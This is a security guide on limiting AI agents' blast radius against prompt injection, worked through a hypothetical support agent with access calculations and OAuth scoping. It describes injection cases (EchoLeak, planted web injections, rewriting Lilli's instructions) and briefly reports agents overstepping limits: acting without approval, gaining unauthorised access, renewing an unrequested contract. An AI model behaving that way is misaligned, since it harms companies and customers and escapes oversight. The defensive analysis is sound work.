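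Suppose Larkfield's agent did as well as the best models in Gray Swan's benchmark, with a 2 per cent chance of failure within 15 attempts. Filing 15 tickets takes an attacker almost no effort, and if 35 unrelated attackers each did so, there would be about an even chance that at least one succeeded. Larkfield can lower the odds by blocking accounts that send repeated injections, but it has to notice them first. It should therefore expect an injection to succeed at some point, and use the published rates to choose a model and estimate how often injections will succeed. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved.

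### Demonstrations and real attempts

Researchers have shown that injection can steal data from widely used products. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Cross recounts that an attacker could use it to extract data without the victim clicking on anything. This matters for Larkfield because training employees not to open suspicious messages would not have helped. EchoLeak exposed data that the assistant could already read, so it is evidence that an attacker can abuse an agent's existing authority, but not that he can use it to reach other systems. The OpenClaw test went further, since the testers used a hijacked agent to export tables from an internal database, but it was also a demonstration rather than a real attack.

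To find out what real attackers are trying, Google searched the public web for injections and published the results in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages from the English-speaking web. Google used a program to find pages with well-known injection phrases and its Gemini model to check whether the phrases were out of place, then had people review what remained. The later steps were needed because most of the pages the program found were articles about prompt injection.

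Many of the injections Google found were harmless. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone or add context to a summary. Others tried to make assistants recommend their business or stay off their site. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the reader's files, but these mostly looked like pranks or experiments. Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

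Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from a very low base. The search also covered only known phrases and left out most social media. Above all, it couldn't cover the emails, tickets and shared documents that a company's internal agents read. The findings show that people plant injections and that few of those on public web pages were any good in early 2026, but not how often an injection succeeded.

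Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several websites, which suggested to its researchers that somebody was distributing tools. Google expects attempts to become more common and more skilful because hijacked agents can now do more for attackers, and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

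### Damage without an injection

Two incidents reported in March 2026 show how far damage can spread when a system or employee has broad access, even without prompt injection.

The first was at McKinsey, a consulting firm that had built an AI platform called Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall, a security startup, used an autonomous agent to attack the platform without giving it a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and write to the entire production database within two hours. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 interfaces that required no login and then used SQL injection, an old attack that parameterised queries prevent. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 file names, according to OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive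 Data* (2026).

It also held Lilli's standing instructions. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that an attacker could have rewritten them and quietly changed the assistant's behaviour for every user, with much the same effect as a successful injection into every conversation at once. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day.

CodeWall may have overstated the damage. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary based on public reports, found the flaw credible but the claimed scope "not fully evidenced". The OECD's entry, an AI-generated summary, states that no client data was compromised, while Wharton describes the messages as covering mergers, strategy and client work. Both could be true if CodeWall's agent had access to the messages but nobody took them. The commentary was written without access to McKinsey's forensic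 findings, so it leaves the scope uncertain but doesn't show that it was small. Whatever the true scope, if Lilli had kept its instructions in a separate store that the web interface couldn't write to, the same flaw would not have let anyone change them.

An engineer at Meta followed faulty guidance from an internal AI agent and exposed sensitive company and user data to colleagues who wouldn't normally have had access to it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed this account. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classified its severity as Sev 1. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the agent acted without approval.

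If Knowles's account is complete, restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer had the authority to make the change. Larkfield would face the same problem if an administrator asked its coding agent how to fix a connection error and pasted the suggested firewall rule into the live system. Requiring a second person to approve any change that widens access could catch this kind of mistake, whether a person or an agent proposed the change.

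In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes.

### Losses from injection

In 2026, McKerchar called the threat from injection "still mostly theory" in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide for the security company Sophos. He wrote that there had been no high-profile, widely understood, enterprise-wide catastrophe, and advised companies to use the time to contain their agents.

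Later events make the statement look too reassuring if it is taken to cover AI agents in general, but they do not contradict McKerchar's narrower point about injection. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whom the company found inside a customer's network in May, running about a dozen AI agents there to write malware and test it against security products. He later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. The laboratories' July incidents also involved real systems outside the tests. However, the Sophos attacker controlled his own agents from the start, and the laboratories' models were not following a stranger's hidden text.

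There is some evidence of smaller losses. According to Cross, IBM puts the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. If that figure is accurate, some companies have already lost money this way, but an average doesn't show how many, or whether the attackers got beyond the first system.

The lack of famous cases is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a demand for payment. An injected agent uses a valid login to do things it often does anyway, so a company may not notice the theft or may blame an employee. On the other hand, attacks may be rare because criminals can still get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched software, and so have little reason to try injections that may fail.

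The evidence for containment is therefore uneven in quality. Testers have repeatedly found that models follow injected instructions, and Google has found attempts on live websites. McKinsey's flaw and Meta's mistake are real examples of broad access making a single error much worse. The evidence that a hijacked agent can reach the rest of a company's network comes from demonstrations, such as the OpenClaw test, and the evidence that injected text can spread from agent to agent comes from laboratory experiments and simulations. Larkfield can close the route from the support agent to the build server without waiting for a real case of either, because the agent doesn't need that route.

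## Measuring an agent's blast radius

Before Larkfield restricts the agent, it needs to write down what the agent can affect now and by what routes. It can then identify access to remove and have a baseline number for judging each security measure.

Suppose Larkfield has grown. It now sells receipt scanners as well as accounting software, has 50,000 customers and runs 200 internal services, such as databases, file stores and staff websites. The support agent still answers customers' tickets, and it needs four of the 200 services to do so: tickets (which it also uses to send replies), orders, deliveries and help articles.

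### The inventory

The inventory starts with a list of every agent and its owner. The owner can explain what the agent is for, and nobody can identify its unnecessary access without knowing that. The list should include agents that employees built for themselves in office software, because these can have as much access as the ones the IT department installed.

The next step is to list each agent's tools, credentials and network routes. The entry for a tool should give the most it can do, which may be more than its description suggests. For example, a tool called "order search" might accept any database command. Part of this list can be produced automatically. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a program that works out what an MCP server, which supplies tools to agents, can do. In a test that checked 48 servers for 17 capabilities each, such as running shell commands, the program agreed with a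 human-written list in 787 of the 816 cases. It made at least one mistake on 20 of the servers, so its output is a good draft for a person to correct. One developer also found the categories too coarse. He wanted the list to name the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that a server used, instead of granting it all of them, which often include passwords.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, warn that a company's record of the permissions it has issued may miss credentials contained in tools and old credentials kept by tool servers. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. If the user logs it in with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every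 repository the user can open. An inventory entry that just reads "GitHub" would not show which tools the assistant has or which repositories it can reach.

The routes used to measure blast radius should come from the firewall's actual rules, since these may allow an agent to reach many more systems than it is supposed to contact. Treadwell (2026), in *How do I enforce least privilege access for AI agents?*, describes an agent whose credentials covered only the two interfaces it needed. Its account still logged in to a file share in another part of the network, because nothing blocked the connection. Treadwell is the marketing chief of Elisity, which sells network segmentation, and he doesn't name the company involved, but the mistake he describes is plausible.

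The last entry for each agent marks which of its inputs an outsider can write. Tickets are the obvious example at Larkfield, but the agent also reads the delivery notes on orders, where a customer can type instructions. Larkfield can use these marks to decide which agents to deal with first.

### The algorithm

With the inventory complete, Larkfield can compute what an attacker could use through the agent:

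1. Let *C* be the set of credentials the agent has, and let *U*, the set of services it can use, be empty.
2. Add a service to *U* if a route to it exists and it either needs no login or accepts a credential in *C*.
3. Add to *C* any credentials that the agent could read in the services in *U*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither set grows.

A route can be indirect. If the agent can run commands on a machine in *U*, it can also connect to whatever that machine can connect to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines the blast radius as what a mistake or compromise can reach before someone or something has to make a new authorisation decision, so a credential doesn't count if a person has to approve each login.

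The loop always ends because there are finitely many services and credentials to add. The order in which Larkfield checks the services doesn't affect the result, because nothing is ever removed from either set. This assumes that an attacker never loses access once he has it, which is pessimistic, since a real attacker may be locked out halfway. But the assumption means the program needs only one yes or no for each of Larkfield's 200 services, when it might otherwise have to consider all 2^200 combinations of usable and unusable services.

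This is a simple form of attack graph, a map of the steps by which an attacker can get from one system to another. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) traces the idea to the researchers Phillips and Swiler, and later tools drew the graphs automatically. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes one of the best-known tools. An administrator supplies facts, such as which machines can connect and who has an account where, and the program applies general rules to them. For example, an attacker who can run code on a machine can connect to anything that machine can reach over the network. The program then compares the access an attacker could gain with a list of permitted access, and reports any access the policy doesn't allow. Once it had the facts, it could analyse a network of thousands of machines in seconds, so a short script will do for Larkfield's 200 services.

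*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to AI agents. It adds facts that closely match the inventory above: which agents take input from users, which tools each one has, which agents contact outside systems, and which pass data to each other directly or through shared storage. In tests on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, it produced multi-step attack paths that ended in stolen data or false information for the user.

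### Larkfield's baseline

Nothing on Larkfield's network blocks the agent, so it can connect to all 200 services. It shares a login account with several other programs, and that account gives it access to 60 services, including the four it needs. Another 12 need no login, because the engineers who set them up assumed that only employees would connect. The agent can therefore use 72 services immediately.

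One of the 12 is a wiki where engineers share setup guides that contain working credentials for 20 more services. The 60 include a build server and a deployment store, which holds the passwords that new software needs when it starts. Together these two hold credentials for another 30 services. None of the 50 added services contains a credential for anything new, so the loop stops at 122.

| Pass | How the agent gets in | Services added | Total |
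|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared account | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | No login needed | 12 | 72 |
| 2 | Credentials in the wiki | 20 | 92 |
| 2 | Credentials in the build server and deployment store | 30 | 122 |
| 3 | Nothing new | 0 | 122 |

The agent can use 118 services that its task doesn't require. A reviewer who looked only at the shared account's permissions would have counted 60 services and missed more than half of the total.

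On the other 78 services the agent has reach without authority. Larkfield should record them separately as reachable but not known to be usable.

The count also leaves out Larkfield's other agents, such as the coding agent that reads the support agent's notes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* cautions that such a connection doesn't prove an attack would work from end to end, so Larkfield could repeat the calculation with the coding agent's credentials in *C* and keep the two totals separate.

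### Depth as well as count

A count of services gives the canteen menu the same weight as the customer orders. Larkfield should therefore also record, for each service, which operations the agent can carry out and on what share of the records. Cloud providers already sort operations in a way that helps. Parkinson and colleagues note that Amazon classifies each operation as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions.

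For the four services that the support agent needs, the result looks like this:

| Service | What one ticket needs | What the shared account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read and answer that ticket | Read, change and delete every ticket |
| Orders | Read one customer's orders | Read, change and delete the orders of all 50,000 customers |
| Deliveries | Read one customer's deliveries | Read, change and delete the deliveries of all 50,000 customers |
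| Help articles | Read published articles | Read, change and delete every article |

An injection could thus expose or destroy every customer's records without touching any of the 118 unnecessary services.

The operations an agent uses and the records it opens should be measured separately. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can read 500 sales records and opens one in 90 days. The employee has used 100 per cent of their read permission but only 0.2 per cent of the records it covers. A company that measured only the permission would conclude that there was no unused access to remove.

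Combining everything into one score can hide what matters most. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme that charges agents for the authority they hold, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They deliberately leave confidentiality out of these weights and handle it elsewhere in the scheme. If Larkfield used the weights alone, permission to read every customer's orders would score 1, lower than the 3 for permission to correct a help article.

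### How far to trust the map

Attack graphs predicted compromises poorly in at least one realistic test. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) ran the attack graph tool MulVAL on data about 199 machines in eight invented organisations, then let two teams of security specialists attack the machines for two days. The teams broke into 29 per cent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for those it had classed as possible to compromise.

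Sommestad and Sandström mostly blame the data. The list of software flaws came from an automatic scanner, and earlier research had found that such scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. MulVAL also misinterpreted some of the scanner's output. The exercise favoured the attackers, since the machines ran outdated software and simulated employees opened every attachment. Larkfield's calculation uses routes and logins instead of a list of flaws, and these are easier to record completely. The test is still a good reason not to assume that a machine is safe because there is no known way into it.

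*PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for removing tools that agents don't need, reports a more recent and better result. It compared a map of the tools an agent could reach with those it actually reached, over 200 random combinations of permitted tools and starting points. The map included 93.8 per cent of the tools the agent reached. It also listed an average of 0.7 tools that the agent didn't reach, mainly where one tool's output had the right format for another but made no sense as its input. The test measured movement between an agent's tools, which is a smaller problem than movement across a company's network.

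Anyone mapping an agent's access also has to decide how to treat links they can't confirm. BloodHound Enterprise, a commercial product that draws attack graphs, leaves them out, according to *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026). Shamir, who works for the vendor, argues that a graph is useful only if each link is defensible. Omitting doubtful links spares administrators false alarms but can understate the blast radius. For containment, a missed route generally does more harm than a false one, so Larkfield should keep doubtful links in the inventory, marked as doubtful, and calculate the total both with and without them.

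### How inventories go wrong

The most serious omission is an agent that nobody registered, because its whole blast radius is missing. A developer might start one on their own machine and never tell the IT department. If it uses a vendor's model, it may show up as traffic to that vendor from a machine that isn't in the inventory, or as an unexplained item on the vendor's bill. It is harder to spot if it runs a local model and logs in as the developer, since the logs then show only the developer's name. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a survey in which most organisations had trouble telling AI agents from humans.

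Another error is to record the rights of the employee using the agent when the agent acts with someone else's rights. Shamir explains that in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, an agent may log in to other systems as the employee who built it. A junior employee can then use the agent to get data he couldn't open himself, and so can a stranger if the agent accepts questions from anyone with the link. One sign of this error is that two users with very different rights ask the agent the same question and both get the full answer. Another is that a service's logs show activity under the builder's account while he is on holiday.

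Shamir also warns about the templates that Microsoft's system uses to create agent identities. An attacker who takes over a template may be able to log in as every agent made from it, so the inventory should list control of a template as a credential for all of those agents.

An inventory can also go out of date within a month. *AI-Speed Risk Requires Identity-Defined Reachability* (Griffiths, 2026) describes internal systems that become widely reachable as exceptions accumulate over the years in lists of permitted connections. (Griffiths works for NetFoundry, which sells an alternative to such lists.) If the agent connects to a service that the map shows as blocked, somebody has probably added a route. But traffic logs don't show a new route that the agent has never used, and an attacker can still use it. Larkfield should therefore compare the firewall's current rules with the ones it used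 for the calculation and run the calculation again whenever they differ, though only a live test can confirm that a route is closed.

Traffic logs are better evidence of what an agent needs. Treadwell recommends recording what an agent contacts for a while, then permitting only that. The recording period has to be long enough to include rare jobs, or Larkfield will block something the agent needs once a quarter. Treadwell considers a sudden rise in refused connections one of the clearer signs that someone is trying to extend an agent's access, though it could also mean that the inventory left out a service the agent needs. Larkfield currently blocks nothing, so it has no refusals to look at.

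### How many rights go unused

Larkfield's agent needs only 4 of the 60 services its account can reach. Surveys suggest that it is normal for accounts to have far more access than anyone uses, but most of the figures come from companies that sell software for removing unused access, so they should be read with some caution.

The largest study, by the vendors Cyera and Oso, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and that those who did used 17 per cent of their permissions. The headline doesn't follow from these figures, because 96 per cent is the share of workers who were inactive, not the share of permissions that were unused. If every worker held the same number of permissions, the share in use would be 17 per cent of 4 per cent, or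 less than 1 per cent.

The two vendors also disagree about their own results. According to Cyera's summary, 13 per cent of workers can reach regulated data, such as health records, and 31 per cent can change or delete it, which can't both be true. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* applies the 31 per cent to sensitive data in general, which makes more sense. It also reports that workers touched 9 per cent of the sensitive data they could reach. Most access probably does go unused, but the study's exact percentages are uncertain. They also describe people, so they apply to an agent only if a company gives it an employee's permissions.

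Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* is more relevant to agents, because most of the accounts it covers belong to programs. Of the accounts with sensitive permissions, 92 per cent didn't use them in 90 days. Sonrai then applies the 92 per cent to every account in a hypothetical company, including those without sensitive permissions, which overstates the problem. It concedes that the measurement predates the spread of AI agents. The figure appears to come from a Sonrai study of only 25 large enterprises, which SC Media reported in *Lax cloud resource monitoring exposes sensitive data*.

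The closest data on AI agents' own permissions comes from Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), which draws on records from its customers' cloud systems. Tenable found that 70 per cent of the roles (sets of permissions that a program can take on) created for agents in Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive. In 18 per cent of organisations, Amazon's AI services could take on a role with excessive permissions. The AI data, collected up to December 2025, show that companies leave unused roles in place that an attacker could exploit, but they don't show how much of its access a working agent uses.

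Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that automatically build and test code), of which 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. A script does the same thing every time, so its needs are much easier to work out than an agent's. If people who write scripts nearly always grant too many permissions, people who set up agents are unlikely to do better.

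All this suggests that Larkfield can remove much of the agent's access without affecting its work, provided it checks for rare tasks first. Trusting the agent not to use the excess access would be a mistake even without an attacker. In a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, six chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30 per cent of cases.

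## Scoping the agent's identity and rights

Scoping starts with deciding whether the agent should have a given kind of access at all. Larkfield's support agent needs four services, one of which holds the orders of 50,000 customers. Larkfield could withhold the orders and let the agent answer only from help articles, or grant access and limit what the agent does with it.

### Whether to grant the access

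ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would probably withhold the orders from the agent, because their May 2026 guidance rules out broad access and limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* says the advice is for high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, but the agencies also address it to industry.

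The agencies' reason is that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it adds. In their procurement example, the company gave its agent broad access to reduce friction. It reviewed the permissions only once, at deployment, even though other agents later began to trust the agent's output.

Another of their scenarios is closer to Larkfield. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions made at startup, the attacker can use it for sensitive account operations. He then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again at every request could have stopped him at the account operations.

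The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent. A customer can track a parcel on an ordinary web page that shows the delivery record, and prompt injection can't affect that page. Larkfield could handle tracking questions this way and keep the agent for other questions.

Companies that build agents reply that a tightly restricted agent may not be worth having. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable, and that permissions that expire after each task work poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that controls that block legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools.

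The warning is plausible, though both organisations have an interest in wide adoption. If Larkfield's agent can't look up orders, a support worker may paste them into a chatbot on a personal account, where none of Larkfield's limits apply. Weak security also discourages adoption. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among responses to a US government inquiry about agents that security concerns were holding adoption back.

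The disagreement is about whether an agent should read a customer's orders. Nobody involved defends giving Larkfield's agent access to the other 118 services or the ability to delete every order in the company.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of abilities are much more dangerous than any one ability alone. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three preconditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data outside.

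The outside channel is hard to rule out because any web request, even one that loads an image, can carry stolen data in its address. A single product can also supply the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

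However, an injected agent can do damage without sending anything out, for instance by deleting orders. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, conceded that the trifecta covers only theft, and recommended a broader rule that Meta had just published. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
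- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers any alteration, such as deleting a record. An agent that needs all three in one session should not work on its own. It needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

Larkfield's support agent has all three because it reads strangers' tickets, looks up orders and sends replies. So it breaks both rules, and each way of complying has a drawback.

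| Property removed | How Larkfield could remove it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accept tickets only from people it trusts | Nearly all tickets |
| B | Give the agent only help articles | Answers about orders and deliveries |
| C | Have an employee approve every reply | Much of the labour the agent saves |

Meta also suggests removing C by letting an email agent write only to trusted recipients. This doesn't work for customer support, because the recipient is whoever wrote the ticket, who may be the attacker. Meta allows some agents to switch properties partway through a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Switching doesn't help Larkfield's agent, because it has to send its reply last.

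Both rules treat each property as present or absent, so they don't distinguish an agent that can read one customer's orders from one that can read 50,000 customers' orders. The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time. The support agent could copy an attacker's text into an internal note, which another agent may read in a new session. If Larkfield classes internal notes as trusted, the rule would let the second agent open private data and make changes without supervision.

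An agent can also do harm with only A and C. At Larkfield, an injection could make an agent that reads tickets and edits help articles replace the support telephone number in an article with a fraudster's. That agent might appear to comply with the rule because the articles are public. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and calls it a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs.

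### A separate identity

Larkfield first takes the support agent off the shared account. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a registry of approved agents. Systems should then refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. With a separate account, Larkfield can remove rights from the agent or disable it without disrupting the other programs.

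Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists agent identity with scoped credentials among the most common requests in filings to NIST, the US standards agency.

The agent's account should also be separate from any employee's, so that the agent doesn't get all of that employee's rights and the logs show whether the agent or the employee took an action. OpenAI recommends identifying the task as well as the agent. Larkfield's agent answers thousands of tickets, so an investigator who knows only that the support agent opened an order can't tell which ticket led it to do so.

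### Rights for each task

The rights an agent needs are harder to decide in advance than those an ordinary program needs. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission from the AI company Perplexity, argues that agents change basic assumptions about the limits of authority and the predictability of programs. Larkfield can't predict which lookups a ticket will require, but it knows which customer the ticket is from and can limit the agent's rights to that customer's records.

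OpenAI describes a two-stage way to do this. When a task begins, the system creates a task token, which records the agent, the person it is working for and what the task permits. The agent's program exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each for a specific resource and action. For a ticket about a late receipt scanner, it might get one credential for reading the customer's orders and another for reading the deliveries. The orders service would refuse a request for anyone else's records, whatever the model output. The customer number in the token has to come from the ticket system's records, because if the model supplied it, an injection could cause the model to request a token for a different customer.

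These credentials should expire within minutes. If a ticket takes the agent two minutes and each credential lasts five, an attacker who finds an old credential in a log can't use it. Short lifetimes also help when Larkfield shuts the agent down, because stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel the credentials already issued for it. Short lifetimes do little against an injection that acts at once, since the agent has valid credentials while it reads the attacker's ticket. In that case, the limit to one customer protects the other 49,999.

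Most tickets only require the agent to read data, so Larkfield can also separate read access from write access. ASD's ACSC suggests distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them, and says that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Larkfield's agent could read the customer's orders and deliveries and the help articles. Its only write permission would be to add a reply to the ticket it is working on.

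If a customer submits a ticket to have a parcel sent elsewhere, the agent could enter the order number and new address on a form, and a separate program that never reads the ticket could make the change. A prompt-injected agent could still enter a false address, but it couldn't use that program to delete the order, because the form has no field for that.

### Delegation

Requests to the orders service need to identify both the agent and the customer it is acting for. If the agent logs in only as itself, the service applies the agent's rights to every ticket, which creates a confused deputy problem. If the agent logs in as the customer, the service can't give it fewer rights than the customer has.

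OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person authorise a program to use a service without giving it their password. Frontier Model Forum points out that it was designed around a single authenticated identity, either a person or a machine. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a token name both. The program presents one token for the person and another for itself, and an authorisation server issues a combined token. Its subject field, `sub`, identifies the person, and its actor field, `act`, identifies the program. For a Larkfield ticket, the subject would be the customer and the actor the support agent.

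The service can then allow only what both the user and the agent may do, as Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends. Suppose a customer may read his own orders and change their delivery addresses, while the support agent may read anyone's orders but change none. When the agent acts for that customer, it can read his orders but can't change them or read anyone else's. The service has to make this check itself, using the token's actor field. If it ignores that field, it would give the agent all of the customer's rights.

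If an agent passes work to another agent, the new agent becomes the current actor, and the token can list the earlier ones inside the actor field. Under RFC 8693, services should use only the subject and the current actor to decide on access, and treat earlier actors as a record. If the support agent hands a task to a more powerful agent, the list of actors will help an investigator but won't restrict the second agent. The authorisation server has to restrict it by issuing a narrower token at each handover.

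MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. As revised in 2025, they require a program to state which MCP server it is requesting a token for, and require that server to reject tokens issued for any other. The server also may not forward the token to the service behind it, and must obtain a separate one. Without these rules, a token for Larkfield's help articles might also work on its orders. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules don't apply to servers that run on the same machine as the agent and take credentials from its settings, so Larkfield can't assume that an MCP server checks tokens.

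Standards specifically for agents are less settled. A proposal on agent authentication that OpenAI cites was still an individual draft in August 2026, not an internet standard. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions have asked NIST for guidance on how agents can authenticate on a person's behalf without exposing that person's credentials.

### Privileges that follow the author of the text

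Larkfield can use delegation to apply the rule in David C's post that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. If the token's subject is the customer who wrote the ticket, an injection in that ticket can fetch only records that the customer could already look up.

This works only if Larkfield knows who wrote the ticket. A customer who logs in before filing one has proved his identity. The sender's address on an email is easy to forge, so the agent should treat an emailed ticket as coming from a stranger and answer it from the public help articles.

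The rule becomes stricter when the agent reads text from several people, because any of that text could contain an injection. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of rights of everyone whose text is in the conversation, the agent may keep only the rights that all of them share, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ. This set can shrink as the agent reads more, but never grow. Suppose a customer forwards an email from a courier who has no right to see the customer's orders. The agent would lose access to those orders when it opened the email, and could regain it only in a new session without the courier's text.

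This rule therefore reduces the agent's usefulness most on long tasks that draw on many sources. Larkfield's agent couldn't compare tickets from several customers to spot a faulty batch of scanners, because no customer may read another's tickets. It also couldn't issue a refund, since customers can't issue refunds to themselves. David C gives the example of an agent that reads emails from strangers, which under this rule should have no access to privileged tools.

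Larkfield can recover some of these uses with ordinary code. For example, a program could count complaints by product number and pass only the totals to another agent. David C suggests that a task may not be a good use for a language model if neither such code nor human approval makes the remaining risk tolerable.

### Human approval for listed actions

Larkfield may decide to let the agent propose refunds, with an employee approving each one. ASD's ACSC says that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Its examples include resetting systems, opening outbound network connections and deleting critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it, because an attacker may want to remove the evidence.

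A monetary limit isn't enough. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. Larkfield's list should therefore include new commitments of any size as well as large refunds.

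The person approving a request has to see what it will do. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Larkfield's program should take these details from the tool call itself, because a summary written by the model might repeat the attacker's description of the action. Okta describes sending the request to a reviewer through a separate device or channel, while the agent waits without the extra privilege until the reviewer answers.

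Approval can also come too late. Even if an employee approves the agent's replies, an injection may be able to use another permitted route to send out sensitive records the agent has already read, so Larkfield still has to limit what the agent can read.

### The effect on Larkfield's total

Larkfield now gives the support agent its own account, valid only on the four services it needs, and repeats the blast-radius calculation.

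| Pass | How the agent gets in | Services added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own account | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | No login needed | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | Credentials in the wiki | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | Nothing new | 0 | 36 |

The number of services the agent can reach falls from 122 to 36. Of the 86 it can no longer reach, 56 were open to it only because it shared an account with other programs. The other 30 required credentials from the build server and deployment store, which the agent can no longer access.

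Changing the agent's account does not affect its access to the 32 unnecessary services that remain. Requiring a login on the wiki would reduce the total to 15, because the agent would lose access to the wiki and the 20 services it opens. Larkfield would first have to find every program that reads the wiki without logging in.

The count understates the improvement on the four services the agent needs. Previously, the agent could change or delete the records of all 50,000 customers. With credentials for each task, it can read one customer's records and write one reply. It can still open a network connection to all 200 services, because scoping its credentials doesn't restrict network connections.

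### How scoping goes wrong

OAuth tokens carry scopes, which are labels for what the token permits. The service defines the available scopes, and they may be too coarse for the task. If Larkfield's orders service offers only one scope for reading orders, every token with that scope covers all 50,000 customers. The GitHub token that gave a coding assistant about 40 tools when it needed two is a real example of this problem. To limit each token to one customer, Larkfield would have to make the orders service also check the customer named in the token, or put a program in front of the service to do that check.

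A scope that fits today may also become too broad. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector can gain the ability to write after an update. Larkfield should block new functions until someone has reviewed them, even in connectors it already trusts.

Rights also accumulate, and Okta likewise blames access that was granted for development and never narrowed. Okta sells software for managing access and gives no measurements, but Tenable's finding that 70 per cent of agent roles in one Amazon service were inactive is consistent with this. Unused rights remain because people complain only when an agent lacks a right it needs. Larkfield can counter this by giving every right an end date, so that somebody has to ask to keep it.

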